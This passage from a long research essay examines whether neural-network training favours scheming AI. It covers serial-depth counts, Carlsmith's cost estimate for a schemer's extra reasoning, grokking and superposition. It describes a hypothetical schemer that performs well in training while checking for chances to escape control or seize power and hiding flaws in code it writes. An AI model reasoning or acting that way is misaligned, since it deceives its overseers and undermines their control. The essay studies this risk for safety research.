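with both logarithms rounded up. The largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, comes to 48 × (44 + 10 + 17) = 3,408 steps. Doubling its width would roughly quadruple the arithmetic in its layers and add only 192 steps.

Redwood's detailed count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps, less than half of 4,490. Both counts are for the same network, but Redwood's uses more general gates, which allow several shortcuts. Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value and a sum needs one fewer round. A multiplication and the function that follows it can merge into a single gate. Most of the normalisation can also run alongside other operations instead of before them. These shortcuts reduce a layer with the short attention window from 169 steps to 73.

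A step count therefore means little without the rules for counting. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate by the researcher Fabien Roger that one pass of GPT-3 involves about 400 serial operations. That is about four for each of its 96 layers. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 for the same model. Ratios between models depend less on the counting rules, and Redwood suggests that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

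Redwood found no depth above 17,000 among the open models that reason in ordinary text. Across these models, depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters has about twice the depth. If developers follow a well-known scaling law and increase active parameters with the square root of training compute, and compute continues to grow fivefold a year, depth will double only every three to four years.

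Redwood acknowledges a flaw in counting serial steps that shows up in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest models in the comparison. Twice in each of its 61 layers, the model runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200, yet the procedure has no learned parameters and does almost no arithmetic. If these steps count as zero, the longest remaining path is only 25 per cent shorter, presumably because other long chains run in parallel with them. Redwood considers weighting a path by the amount of arithmetic along it but has not worked out such a measure, so the count still gives a rescaling step the same weight as a step that contributes to a useful inference.

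### A ceiling without a price

Redwood stresses that one can work out the depth before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and how the developers intend to run the model. Training changes the weights but not the arrangement of the operations, so every network that training could produce from Gemma 3 1B's architecture stays within 4,490 steps by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, whether it relies on heuristics or search.

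This is an upper limit, which affects training differently from a penalty on each step. Suppose that one network with this architecture answers by heuristics whose longest chain is 300 steps, and another by a search with a chain of 3,000. If they predict text equally well, they have the same loss, and both take the same time to run. Shortening the search to 2,900 steps would not in itself reduce the second network's loss. A search that needs 6,000 steps is impossible in one pass, however much it would improve the predictions. If the objective penalized each step, the search would score better than the heuristics only if its predictions improved enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra 2,700 steps. Developers can add such a penalty when training networks that determine when to stop computing, but the standard objective doesn't contain one. Something other than the loss might still bias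 training toward short chains, but the upper limit isn't evidence of such a bias.

Unrelated chains can also run in parallel in the same layers, so one long chain doesn't use up depth that other computations need. But the weights they occupy add up, so there can be a penalty under the capacity reading even where there is none under the serial-depth reading.

The definition applies to a network with particular weights, so training could change the true depth. The counting algorithm uses only the architecture. If training set every weight to zero, the output would never vary and the shallowest circuit would have no steps, but the algorithm would still return 4,490. Nobody can compute the true minimum for a trained network of this size. Measuring how much of the available depth a model uses requires experiments on trained models.

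The ceiling of 4,490 steps leaves room for wide searches but rules out long sequences of trial and revision. Suppose that evaluating one chess position takes 200 steps. A network with enough weights can evaluate 1,024 positions in parallel, then pick the best in ten more steps by comparing them in pairs. If each round's result determines which positions to evaluate next, the rounds have to run one after another at 210 steps each, so at most 21 fit in one pass.

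Complexity theory supports this in general terms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, the kind of task Hubinger used in his construction. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size cannot plan in these processes. The researchers infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

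*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can tell whether two points in a network are connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is enough depth because each round of computation can double the length of the paths already found, so ten rounds cover a path of 1,024 links. Under standard conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of every length. Both results also hold for recognising regular languages, a class of problems that includes tracking a changing state through a long series of updates.

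These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the problem size at which a model with 26 or 62 layers fails. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, has asked experts in circuit complexity how much a limit on depth excludes. He reports that they have so far agreed that the limit has to be very low to exclude much, and he doesn't consider a depth in the hundreds low. The post takes him to mean layers. If the experts are right, current models can do a good deal of search within their depth limits, and those limits don't push training toward heuristics over search that fits within them.

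### What is public about the models of late 2026

All of this assumes that each pass goes through the layers once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may go through some of them more than once. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), part of the model is a looped transformer, which sends a token through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Running the whole network k times multiplies its depth by k, though Redwood notes that 60 layers run twice can be about as deep as 120 separate layers run once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, likewise says that reused layers add hidden computation just as ordinary ones do. He also thinks the original press report may have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one.

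Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limits how much depth could have changed, but outsiders can't turn it into an absolute figure because they don't know the depth of closed models. Redwood thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the historical rate of growth, even doubling the depth would take three to four years. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, who objects that Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI could adjust the number of loops and were currently keeping it low.

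If Astra runs the same number of loops on every token, it is still a fixed-compute network, but with a different ceiling from an unlooped one. If the number varies with the difficulty of the token, running time varies within a pass, and an average speed prior could apply in its original sense. Pachocki's statement doesn't settle which is the case. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, and the section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give the number of layers or loops.

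## Carlsmith's estimate: ten steps of reasoning in a thousand-layer network

If scheming takes extra reasoning, the extra computation it needs in a single pass depends on how long that reasoning is. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger described it as a couple of steps. A model that wants gold coins, for example, has to conclude that it will get more of them in the long run by pursuing the training goal for now. A year later, Carlsmith tried to quantify the extra computation, using a kind of argument he had heard from Christiano.

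Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to decide to do well in training. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape human control or seize power. And it may choose to work against its developers before then, for example by hiding weaknesses in the code it writes. Doing this and covering it up both take reasoning.

Carlsmith's calculation covers only the decision. He finds it plausible that this is easy, since the model only has to notice that it will get more of what it wants if it keeps its goal and gains power later. The check looks harder to him, and he compares it to choosing the moment for a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, keep trying to trick people into attempting one, and control much of what they hear. A schemer that thinks too much about this does worse at its task, and training penalises it. Sabotage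 is harder still, and it can also lower the reward directly by making the work worse, however quick the reasoning behind it.

### Ten steps against a simpler goal

Suppose a network has 1,000 layers, about eight times as many as GPT-4 supposedly has, and does fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. Deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, and the network doesn't start working towards reward until it has finished. The decision then uses about

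10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation that could have gone into the task.

Against this stands what a schemer saves. Many different goals give a model a reason to scheme, so training could pick a very simple one, whereas an honest model may need something as complex as honesty for its goal. *Scheming AIs* estimates the difference for a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1 per cent of them store concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then one concept takes at most

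10¹² × 0.01 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters,

or 0.0001 per cent of the total. As a percentage, the speed cost is a thousand times the saving, and Carlsmith thinks it would be strange for the saving to outweigh it.

Even a million parameters overstates how much the schemer saves by having a simpler goal, because a model that plans to look honest has to represent the concept of honesty anyway. Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, likewise objected that a schemer needs a full specification of the training objective in its model of the world. The two models then differ only in which stored concept serves as the goal. *Scheming AIs* considers a hypothetical set of 2⁵⁰ concepts. A 50-bit label can identify any of them, so at one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters.

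### A cost without a delay

The schemer in this example takes as long to answer as its rival, because both networks run all 1,000 layers. It gives up only the other work it could have done in the ten steps. If that work would have improved the output, the training loss favours the rival. Carlsmith allows that training might also favour speed for its own sake, which would be a bias beyond the loss, but the calculation gives no reason to think so.

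The original speed priors would reverse the result. Under the formula 2⁻ᴸ/t, a program that takes 10,010 steps instead of 10,000 loses about 0.1% of its weight, while making a program one bit shorter doubles its weight. A schemer with a goal 50 bits shorter would therefore get far more weight. Comparing percentages makes sense only if steps and parameters are both scarce and the network could use them for something else.

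In a dense transformer, we can measure both the extra reasoning and the savings from a simpler goal in parameters. Every parameter is used on every token, so a layer that has to wait for the decision wastes its parameters as well as its computation. At ten steps per layer, the decision delays one layer in 1,000. In a trillion-parameter model, that layer has about a billion parameters, while a simpler goal saves at most a million.

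### Ten of what?

The ratio of ten steps per layer is an assumption. In Gemma 3 27B, most layers have a chain of 185 steps by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, which count every addition and multiplication along the longest path. Ten such operations are less than 0.1 per cent of the model's 11,662, but they are too few to do any reasoning, so this small share doesn't show that the estimate holds for a network with far fewer layers. The residual stream in this model holds 5,376 numbers per token, and computing one neuron's weighted sum of them takes 14 operations in sequence, one round of multiplication and 13 of addition.

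The share depends heavily on how much of the network one step of reasoning takes:

| One step of reasoning takes | Ten steps take | Share of Gemma 3 27B's depth |
|---|---|---|
| One elementary operation | 10 of 11,662 operations | 0.09% |
| A tenth of a layer | 1 of 62 layers | 1.6% |
| One attention or feed-forward block | 5 of 62 layers | 8% |
| One layer | 10 of 62 layers | 16% |

The argument needs a unit large enough for one inference, such as the inference that poor performance would lead training to change the model's goal. A layer, or one of its two blocks, is a more plausible minimum than an addition, because a block reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds a result that later blocks can use. If each inference takes a layer, ten of them use 16 per cent of Gemma's depth, about 160 times the original estimate. Even in the imaginary 1,000-layer network, they would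 use 1 per cent. Hubinger's couple of steps would take about 3 per cent of Gemma's depth.

Measuring in layers also avoids the disagreement over how to count operations. Ten operations are 0.2 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's depth by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, but 0.5 per cent by the rules in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the source of Redwood's count. The model has 26 layers under both sets of rules. Neither count can establish how many layers a trained network would need for an inference of this kind, which remains unknown.

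### Does the rest of the network have to wait?

Carlsmith assumes that the network finishes deciding before it starts on the task. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the objection that it could do some of both at once. Much of the task is the same whatever the model's motive. For example, any model answering a chemistry question has to parse the question and recall the chemistry. Suppose this takes the first 30 of Gemma's 62 layers. A ten-layer deduction that runs alongside it from the first layer finishes 20 layers before the model has to choose what to say, so it doesn't delay the answer. It uses only some of the weights in those ten layers.

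The penalty is then the number of weights that the reasoning needs. If each of ten inferences takes 100,000 weights, the total is a million. That equals the larger estimate of what a simpler goal saves and is 20,000 times the smaller one. The total could be much lower if the inferences mostly reuse weights the model already has for planning. The argument is now about capacity, and the number of serial steps no longer matters. *Scheming AIs* already notes that the extra reasoning may need parameters of its own, which would make it count against the model on complexity as well as speed.

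A deduction about training in general can begin in the first layer. Checking for a chance to escape is harder to do early, because the network can't judge whether a message is a trap until it has understood the message. A schemer that behaves well by default can still work on the task and the check in parallel, because it needs the result of the check only just before its output. If the check takes more layers than are left, it doesn't fit into the pass.

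Sheffield and colleagues suspect that scheming, in the sense of performing well in training to gain power later, takes a great deal of serial thought. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may eventually have to develop and revise one. If that takes more serial steps than one pass allows, an ordinary transformer has to write some of the reasoning out as a chain of thought, which uses tokens and which developers can read. They use this to argue for keeping models shallow enough to monitor, not to claim that training disfavours scheming. It does limit how much computation scheming can use in Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only reasoning short enough to fit into one pass.

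### A conclusion that the model can store

The decision to do well in training is the same every time, so a model with some form of memory doesn't have to make it again on every pass. Carlsmith discussed this with Hubinger and replied that a stored conclusion takes up space too. If the model stores it in its weights, the added complexity offsets some of the simplicity gained from having a simpler goal. If the conclusion took up as much space as a concept like honesty, it would offset the entire gain.

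He also notes that storage could undo the scheming, because once a stored rule to do well in training produces good behaviour, training might keep the rule and remove the goal that led to it. The check is harder to store, since the model may have to repeat it as circumstances change. The calculation therefore covers the part of scheming that is easiest to store and run in parallel, and omits the part that is more likely to take continuing effort.

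*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* asks more generally whether storing a fact takes less computation than deriving it again by search. The post tentatively answers that it does, since a search has to consider several candidates before finding the right one. This counts against a schemer that starts each training episode with only a simple goal and has to work out both its strategy and what the current task rewards, whereas an honest model stores what it needs. But the same advantage could lead training to produce a schemer that stores its conclusions, and the speed penalty would then mostly disappear. The post concedes something close to this for models with memory that lasts across episodes. They could make a deduction once and reuse it in all later episodes, so there may be no effective speed prior.

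Attention already provides some memory within a single text. If the network makes the deduction while processing an early token, it can look up the result at later tokens instead of repeating the work. But this doesn't make the result available in an earlier layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a transformer only the chain of thought carries information from later layers back to earlier ones. If the deduction finishes in layer 10, later tokens can use it only from layer 11 onwards, so a task that depends on it can't start in an earlier layer than if the network had repeated the work.

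### What the spare steps are worth

If the decision does delay a layer, this raises the loss only if the layer would otherwise have improved the prediction. The layer can add little on a token that the network already predicts almost perfectly, though it may add more on a hard one. Training responds to the average effect across tokens.

As a rough estimate, if doubling a network's size lowers its loss by 5 per cent, and an idle layer is no better than a missing one, then losing 0.1 per cent of the network raises the loss by about 0.007 per cent. Losing ten of 62 layers raises it by about 1.3 per cent, nearly 200 times as much. Under these assumptions, the choice of unit determines whether the increase would be hard to detect or large enough for developers to notice.

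Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how loosely training optimises. With a lot of slack, training may settle on a model that performs slightly worse than another it could have found. He doubts that training is sensitive to 0.1 per cent of the computation or 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. How much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning, or how early they stop training, could easily matter more.

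A tiny difference could still add up if it pushed the weights the same way at every update. This requires a series of small changes leading from the schemer to the better network, each of which lowers the loss. The calculation compares two finished networks, so it doesn't show that such a path exists.

### Where this leaves Carlsmith and Hubinger

Carlsmith calls his estimate "very initial and hazy" and invites people who know more about architectures to improve on it. His best guess is that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it, but he thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter. He doesn't find any of the arguments about the finished model very strong. Overall, *Scheming AIs* gives a probability of about 25 per cent that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

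Developers could try to make extra reasoning a greater disadvantage. Carlsmith mentions putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in readable text and setting traps that take more thought to recognise. He notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

Hubinger agrees that a schemer is slower in some sense but doesn't expect a preference for speed to prevent scheming. In his 2022 talk, he argued that simple functions tend to generalise best in the real world and aren't always the quickest to compute, so a strong preference for speed would make models worse. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger also thinks that training favours simplicity more in larger models, because they have enough computation to run simple but slow algorithms. Part of his evidence is the double-descent result about the smallest model that fits its training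 data. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubts that this result applies to current models, because they don't fit their training data.

As models grow, both quantities in Carlsmith's comparison would shrink as shares of the model. On the trend that Sheffield and colleagues found, a model with sixteen times as many active parameters has about twice the depth. In a dense model, a deduction of fixed length would then take up half as large a share of the depth, while a fixed saving of a million parameters would be a sixteenth as large a share of the parameters. The ratio between the two shares would shift in favour of the speed argument, but both would have less effect on training.

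The calculation doesn't directly show whether training prefers heuristics to search, since the honest model may search just as much as the schemer. Carlsmith comes closer to that question in a separate argument, which compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for a distant payment and the other out of love for stacking bricks. He would bet on the second, who may develop tastes and rules of thumb about bricks that general reasoning about the payment can't replace. A model that devotes all its limited capacity to the task might have a similar advantage over one that uses some of it to work out each time why the task is worth doing. He considers the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

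## Small trained networks: mechanisms compete for weights, not for time

Carlsmith's estimate of how much of a disadvantage scheming is depends on whether the network could make better use of the weights that the extra reasoning takes up. Nobody can yet list the mechanisms in a large language model and count the weights each one uses. But in much smaller networks, researchers can watch two mechanisms for the same task grow and shrink during training.

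### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and researchers train a small transformer on some of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right while doing badly on the test sums. If training continues long enough, test accuracy suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

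Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does after it groks. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. Each hour is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 and 20 add up to 382.3 degrees, which is the same direction as 22.3 degrees, or hour 7. Hour 8 is so close to hour 7 that it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore combines several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a clock that turns 40 times as fast, hours 7 and 8 are 127 degrees apart, and hour 8 scores −0.61.

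Before it groks, the network relies on a mechanism that memorises the training sums. Nanda and colleagues found that the general mechanism develops gradually during this period, and that training later removes the memorised answers. The network does the same amount of computation whichever mechanism it relies on, so running time can't explain why training replaces one with the other.

### Output per unit of weight norm

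Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Developers commonly train with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Training then minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × norm²

where α sets the strength of the decay. The two terms pull in opposite directions. Once the network gets an answer right, larger weights raise that answer's score further above the others, which makes the network more confident and lowers the prediction loss. But larger weights also raise the second term. One mechanism is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm.

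A simplified model in the paper shows how the two mechanisms share the work. Each has a norm P at strength 1 and a norm of w^(1/κ) × P at strength w, where κ describes how quickly the output grows when all of a mechanism's weights grow together. If κ is below 2, the cheapest mix gives each mechanism a strength proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

With κ = 1.2, the value in the paper's simulations, strength scales as P⁻³, so a mechanism that needs half the norm gets eight times the strength. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient mechanism gets all the strength.

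Suppose the two strengths add up to 9 and the general mechanism needs a norm of 4 at strength 1. The memorising mechanism needs a larger norm to store more sums, and it confidently gives a wrong answer on an unseen sum.

| Training set | Norm for memorising | Norm for the general rule | Strength of memorising | Strength of the general rule | Probability of the right answer on an unseen sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
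| Small | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Critical size | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Large | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 96% |

On a training sum, both mechanisms support the right answer, which gets a probability of 98.6 per cent in all three rows, so the prediction loss is the same in each. On the large training set, memorising alone would give a squared norm of about 2,490, compared with 576 for the mix in the table.

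Varma and colleagues tested this account by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. The more examples the networks had to store, the larger the norm they needed to produce the same scores. In networks that relied almost entirely on the general mechanism, the norm didn't depend on the number of examples. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, so the critical size isn't a fixed number.

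The account also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked and continued training them on only a few hundred to about 1,500 of the 12,769 sums. With few enough sums, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "ungrokking". Changing the strength of weight decay hardly changed the number of sums at which it happened, as the account predicts, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both mechanisms in the same proportion. This is the most convincing of their experiments because the networks saw no new examples and the old rule still gave the right answer to every remaining sum.

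Another prediction is that a network with evenly matched mechanisms should end up with middling test accuracy. The researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six finished with middling accuracy. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

In the formula above, weight decay acts through the loss, as a term that developers have added. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, applies it outside the loss by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, which makes it a bias beyond the loss. Either way, weight decay penalises the norm of the weights, not computation time. Ivan Vendrov, an alignment writer who argued that gradient descent doesn't select for search, similarly remarked in reply to Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits that gradient descent holds the time and space a network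 uses fixed and selects for low norm.

Penalizing weight norm can have the opposite effect to penalizing computation time. Hubinger warned that a strong bias towards speed would produce lookup tables. In networks trained on modular addition, weight decay removes the lookup table once there is enough data, because a single rule for all the sums needs less weight norm than storing each sum separately.

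### Challenges to the norm account

Networks can also grok without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which the norm rose while a network learned to generalise on modular addition. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular arithmetic and concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. These results rule out the simplest version of the account, in which a network generalises because its norm shrinks. They don't show that memorising is as efficient as the general rule, because without decay the prediction loss increases the weights of both mechanisms. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for this case and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

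*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) explains the role of weight decay differently. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs, until rounding errors stop it from learning anything more. On this account, weight decay lets learning continue but doesn't favor one mechanism over another. That could explain why grokking takes so long, but it doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network that has already learned the rule loses it.

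*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, which suggested a threshold. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm at a chosen level throughout training. The networks grokked at every level near the usual one, but took longer at higher norms. By their fitted formula, a norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubles the time to grok. The norm therefore affects when a network generalises, but no particular value is necessary. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because a mechanism that produces more output from a fixed total norm still lowers the prediction loss.

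Normalisation is a more serious problem for language models. If a later step rescales a vector, doubling the weights before it doesn't change the output. Truong and colleagues found that normalisation altered the effect of the total norm, and that only the norm of the final table, which turns vectors into predictions, remained consistent at the moment of grokking. Gemma 3 has four normalisations in every layer, so we can't assume that the efficiencies Varma and colleagues measured carry over to it.

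### How much a weight can store

Storage space is a scarce resource, as norm is. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. As they added more strings, the amount of stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 50 bits saved by a schemer's simpler goal equal the storage of about 14 parameters.

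When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised details of individual passages until they were full. With more text, they stored less of this detail and relied more on general patterns. The paper mentions an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in 1,900. Text is redundant, but even if the training data could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the model would have room for only about half a per cent of it. A useless mechanism therefore takes up space that could hold something that improves predictions.

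But spare space doesn't necessarily lead a network to memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. Memorising the answers for half of the possible pairs of 113 numbers would take about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in their setting, so the figure of 3.6 is not universal. At that capacity, a model would need about 55,000 parameters to store the answers. Smaller models have to learn a rule to answer correctly, but Song and Ye found that models somewhat above that size still generalised without memorising first.

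The speed at which each solution could be learned predicted the change. Larger models memorise random labels in fewer passes through the data. Grokking began to appear consistently near the model size at which memorising became as fast as learning the rule, though typically at a size about a third smaller. The relevant speed here is training speed. A mechanism that training finds early can dominate for a while even if a more efficient one later replaces it.

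### More features than dimensions

Mechanisms can also share weights. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents as a direction in its vectors. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector of 1,000 numbers could hold only 1,000 features. In superposition, a network represents more features than that by using directions that are almost at right angles.

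In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

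Sharing causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look partly active. In the pentagon, an active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features opposite. The network's last step sets negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset can remove weak positive ones too. Most of the remaining errors occur when features are active together, which rarely happens if each is rare.

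A simple calculation shows how quickly the penalty for sharing a dimension falls. Two equally important features, each either 0 or 1, can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The network then recovers either feature perfectly when only that one is active, but when both are active they cancel out and it misses both. Alternatively, the network can give the dimension to the first feature and always guess the average value of the second.

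| How often each feature is active | Squared error if they share | Squared error if the network ignores the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 input in 10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1 input in 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

If two features are each active on one input in 100, sharing is worthwhile even when the second is only about a hundredth as important as the first.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a theory of how training allocates dimensions. They define the capacity of a feature with direction Wᵢ as

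Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. Two opposite features get half a dimension each, and each feature in the pentagon gets 0.4, which adds up to the two dimensions available.

If training minimises the loss, it gives capacity to the features that share dimensions until a little more would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for each of them. A feature gets a dimension of its own if more capacity would still reduce the loss faster than λ when it already has a full dimension. It gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss more slowly than λ. Scherlis and colleagues solved a simple network whose neurons square their inputs. If each feature is active on one input in 100, with values of +10 or −10, features share when their importance is between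 about λ/50 and λ. If the features are active often enough, none of them share, and the most important ones get all the dimensions.

This makes opportunity cost precise. When useful features outnumber the dimensions, λ is positive, and any capacity a useless feature has comes from a useful one. If there are at least as many dimensions as useful features, each useful feature can have its own dimension, so λ is zero and a feature in an unused dimension has no opportunity cost.

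Interference probably hurts performance in language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Kong and colleagues in which reducing interference improved performance at a fixed number of parameters.

### From storing features to computing with them

A mechanism has to compute with features, which is harder to do in superposition than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious design has one neuron per pair, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

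Their design gives each neuron a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the active ones and subtracts 1, so it stays at zero unless at least two are active. To compute whether features 17 and 40 are both active, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features change some of these outputs, but averaging keeps the error small as long as few features are active at once. For large networks, this takes far fewer neurons than one per pair of features.

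Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each computing layer to clean up the features. A network of width d can then imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5. If we ignore logarithmic factors, a network of width 1,000 can imitate a circuit of width about 31,600. But the network needs two layers for each layer of the circuit, which doubles the serial depth.

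Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on such savings. For a broad class of tasks, including computing a chosen set of pairwise ANDs, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, though the number they can represent may grow exponentially with n. The limit on computing comes from the weights, which have to specify which features each output depends on. Picking two features out of 100,000 takes about 32 bits, or about nine parameters at 3.6 bits each, however rarely the result is useful.

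A result from October 2026 separates the price of having many features from the price of using many at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, considered m features with random directions, of which k are active on any input. They worked out how wide the shared vector must be for one layer to compute every pairwise AND correctly with high probability. With the best choice of threshold, the width is about

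k × (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

The formula is exact only in the limit of large k, but it shows the pattern:

| Features stored | Active at once | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | about 1,260 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 1,370 |
| 100,000 | 20 | about 2,950 |

Storing ten times as many features takes only 8 per cent more width, but doubling the number active at once more than doubles the width needed. The formula doesn't count the neurons that read the results, since each AND has its own.

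It is less clear to what extent training finds such solutions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that no result yet guarantees that gradient descent reaches the hand-built designs. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network that probably computes in superposition after training on the fourth power of its errors. An earlier version trained on squared errors did not. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1, but under the fourth power it adds as much as 10,000. The fourth power therefore favors computing every function slightly wrong over leaving some out. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, differs from both, so neither result shows how much language models compute in superposition.

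### The price of a rarely used mechanism

Suppose a mechanism does something useful on one input in a million. In superposition, its weights can also serve other mechanisms, and its output interferes with theirs only on that one input. Its benefit is limited to that input too, so rarity alone doesn't make the mechanism worth having. But because it shares its weights and rarely interferes, even a small benefit can be enough to justify it.

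A mechanism made of 1,000 ANDs still takes up at least about 9,000 parameters, at nine per AND, or roughly a millionth of a model with 8 billion. If the model has no spare capacity, those parameters could have been used for something else, but the effect on the loss would be far too small to measure.

Weight decay applies even when a mechanism is inactive. With the learning rate and decay that Varma and colleagues used, each training step shrinks a weight by 0.1 per cent unless the prediction loss pushes it back up. Without that push, a weight has 37 per cent of its original size after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. A mechanism that never affects the training loss would therefore disappear, unless its weights are also useful for something else. This would apply to the part of a schemer's reasoning that never influences its behaviour in training. With a lower learning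 rate or weaker decay, it would disappear more slowly, and with no decay nothing in this calculation would remove it.

Mechanisms therefore compete for weights when a network trains on more information than it can store, as language models do when they learn from trillions of tokens. This competition can disappear when a large model trains further on a small, narrow dataset. Ten thousand examples with 1,000 bits of new information each come to 10 million bits, which would fit into about 2.8 million parameters. The objective no longer rewards most of what the other weights store, so there is little pressure to remove a useless mechanism to make room. Weight decay may still shrink the mechanism, but it has little time to do so in a short training run.

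When space or weight norm is limited, training favours the mechanism that handles the most training cases for the weights it uses. Modular addition is a measured example of the trade-off between storing answers one by one and having a general method, which Hubinger and his commenter discussed without measurements. Neither mechanism searches. A search that covers many situations could win in the same way, but it may need several copies of its evaluating routine within a single pass, and these take up weights that could hold heuristics.

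## Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3: whether answers are settled in early layers

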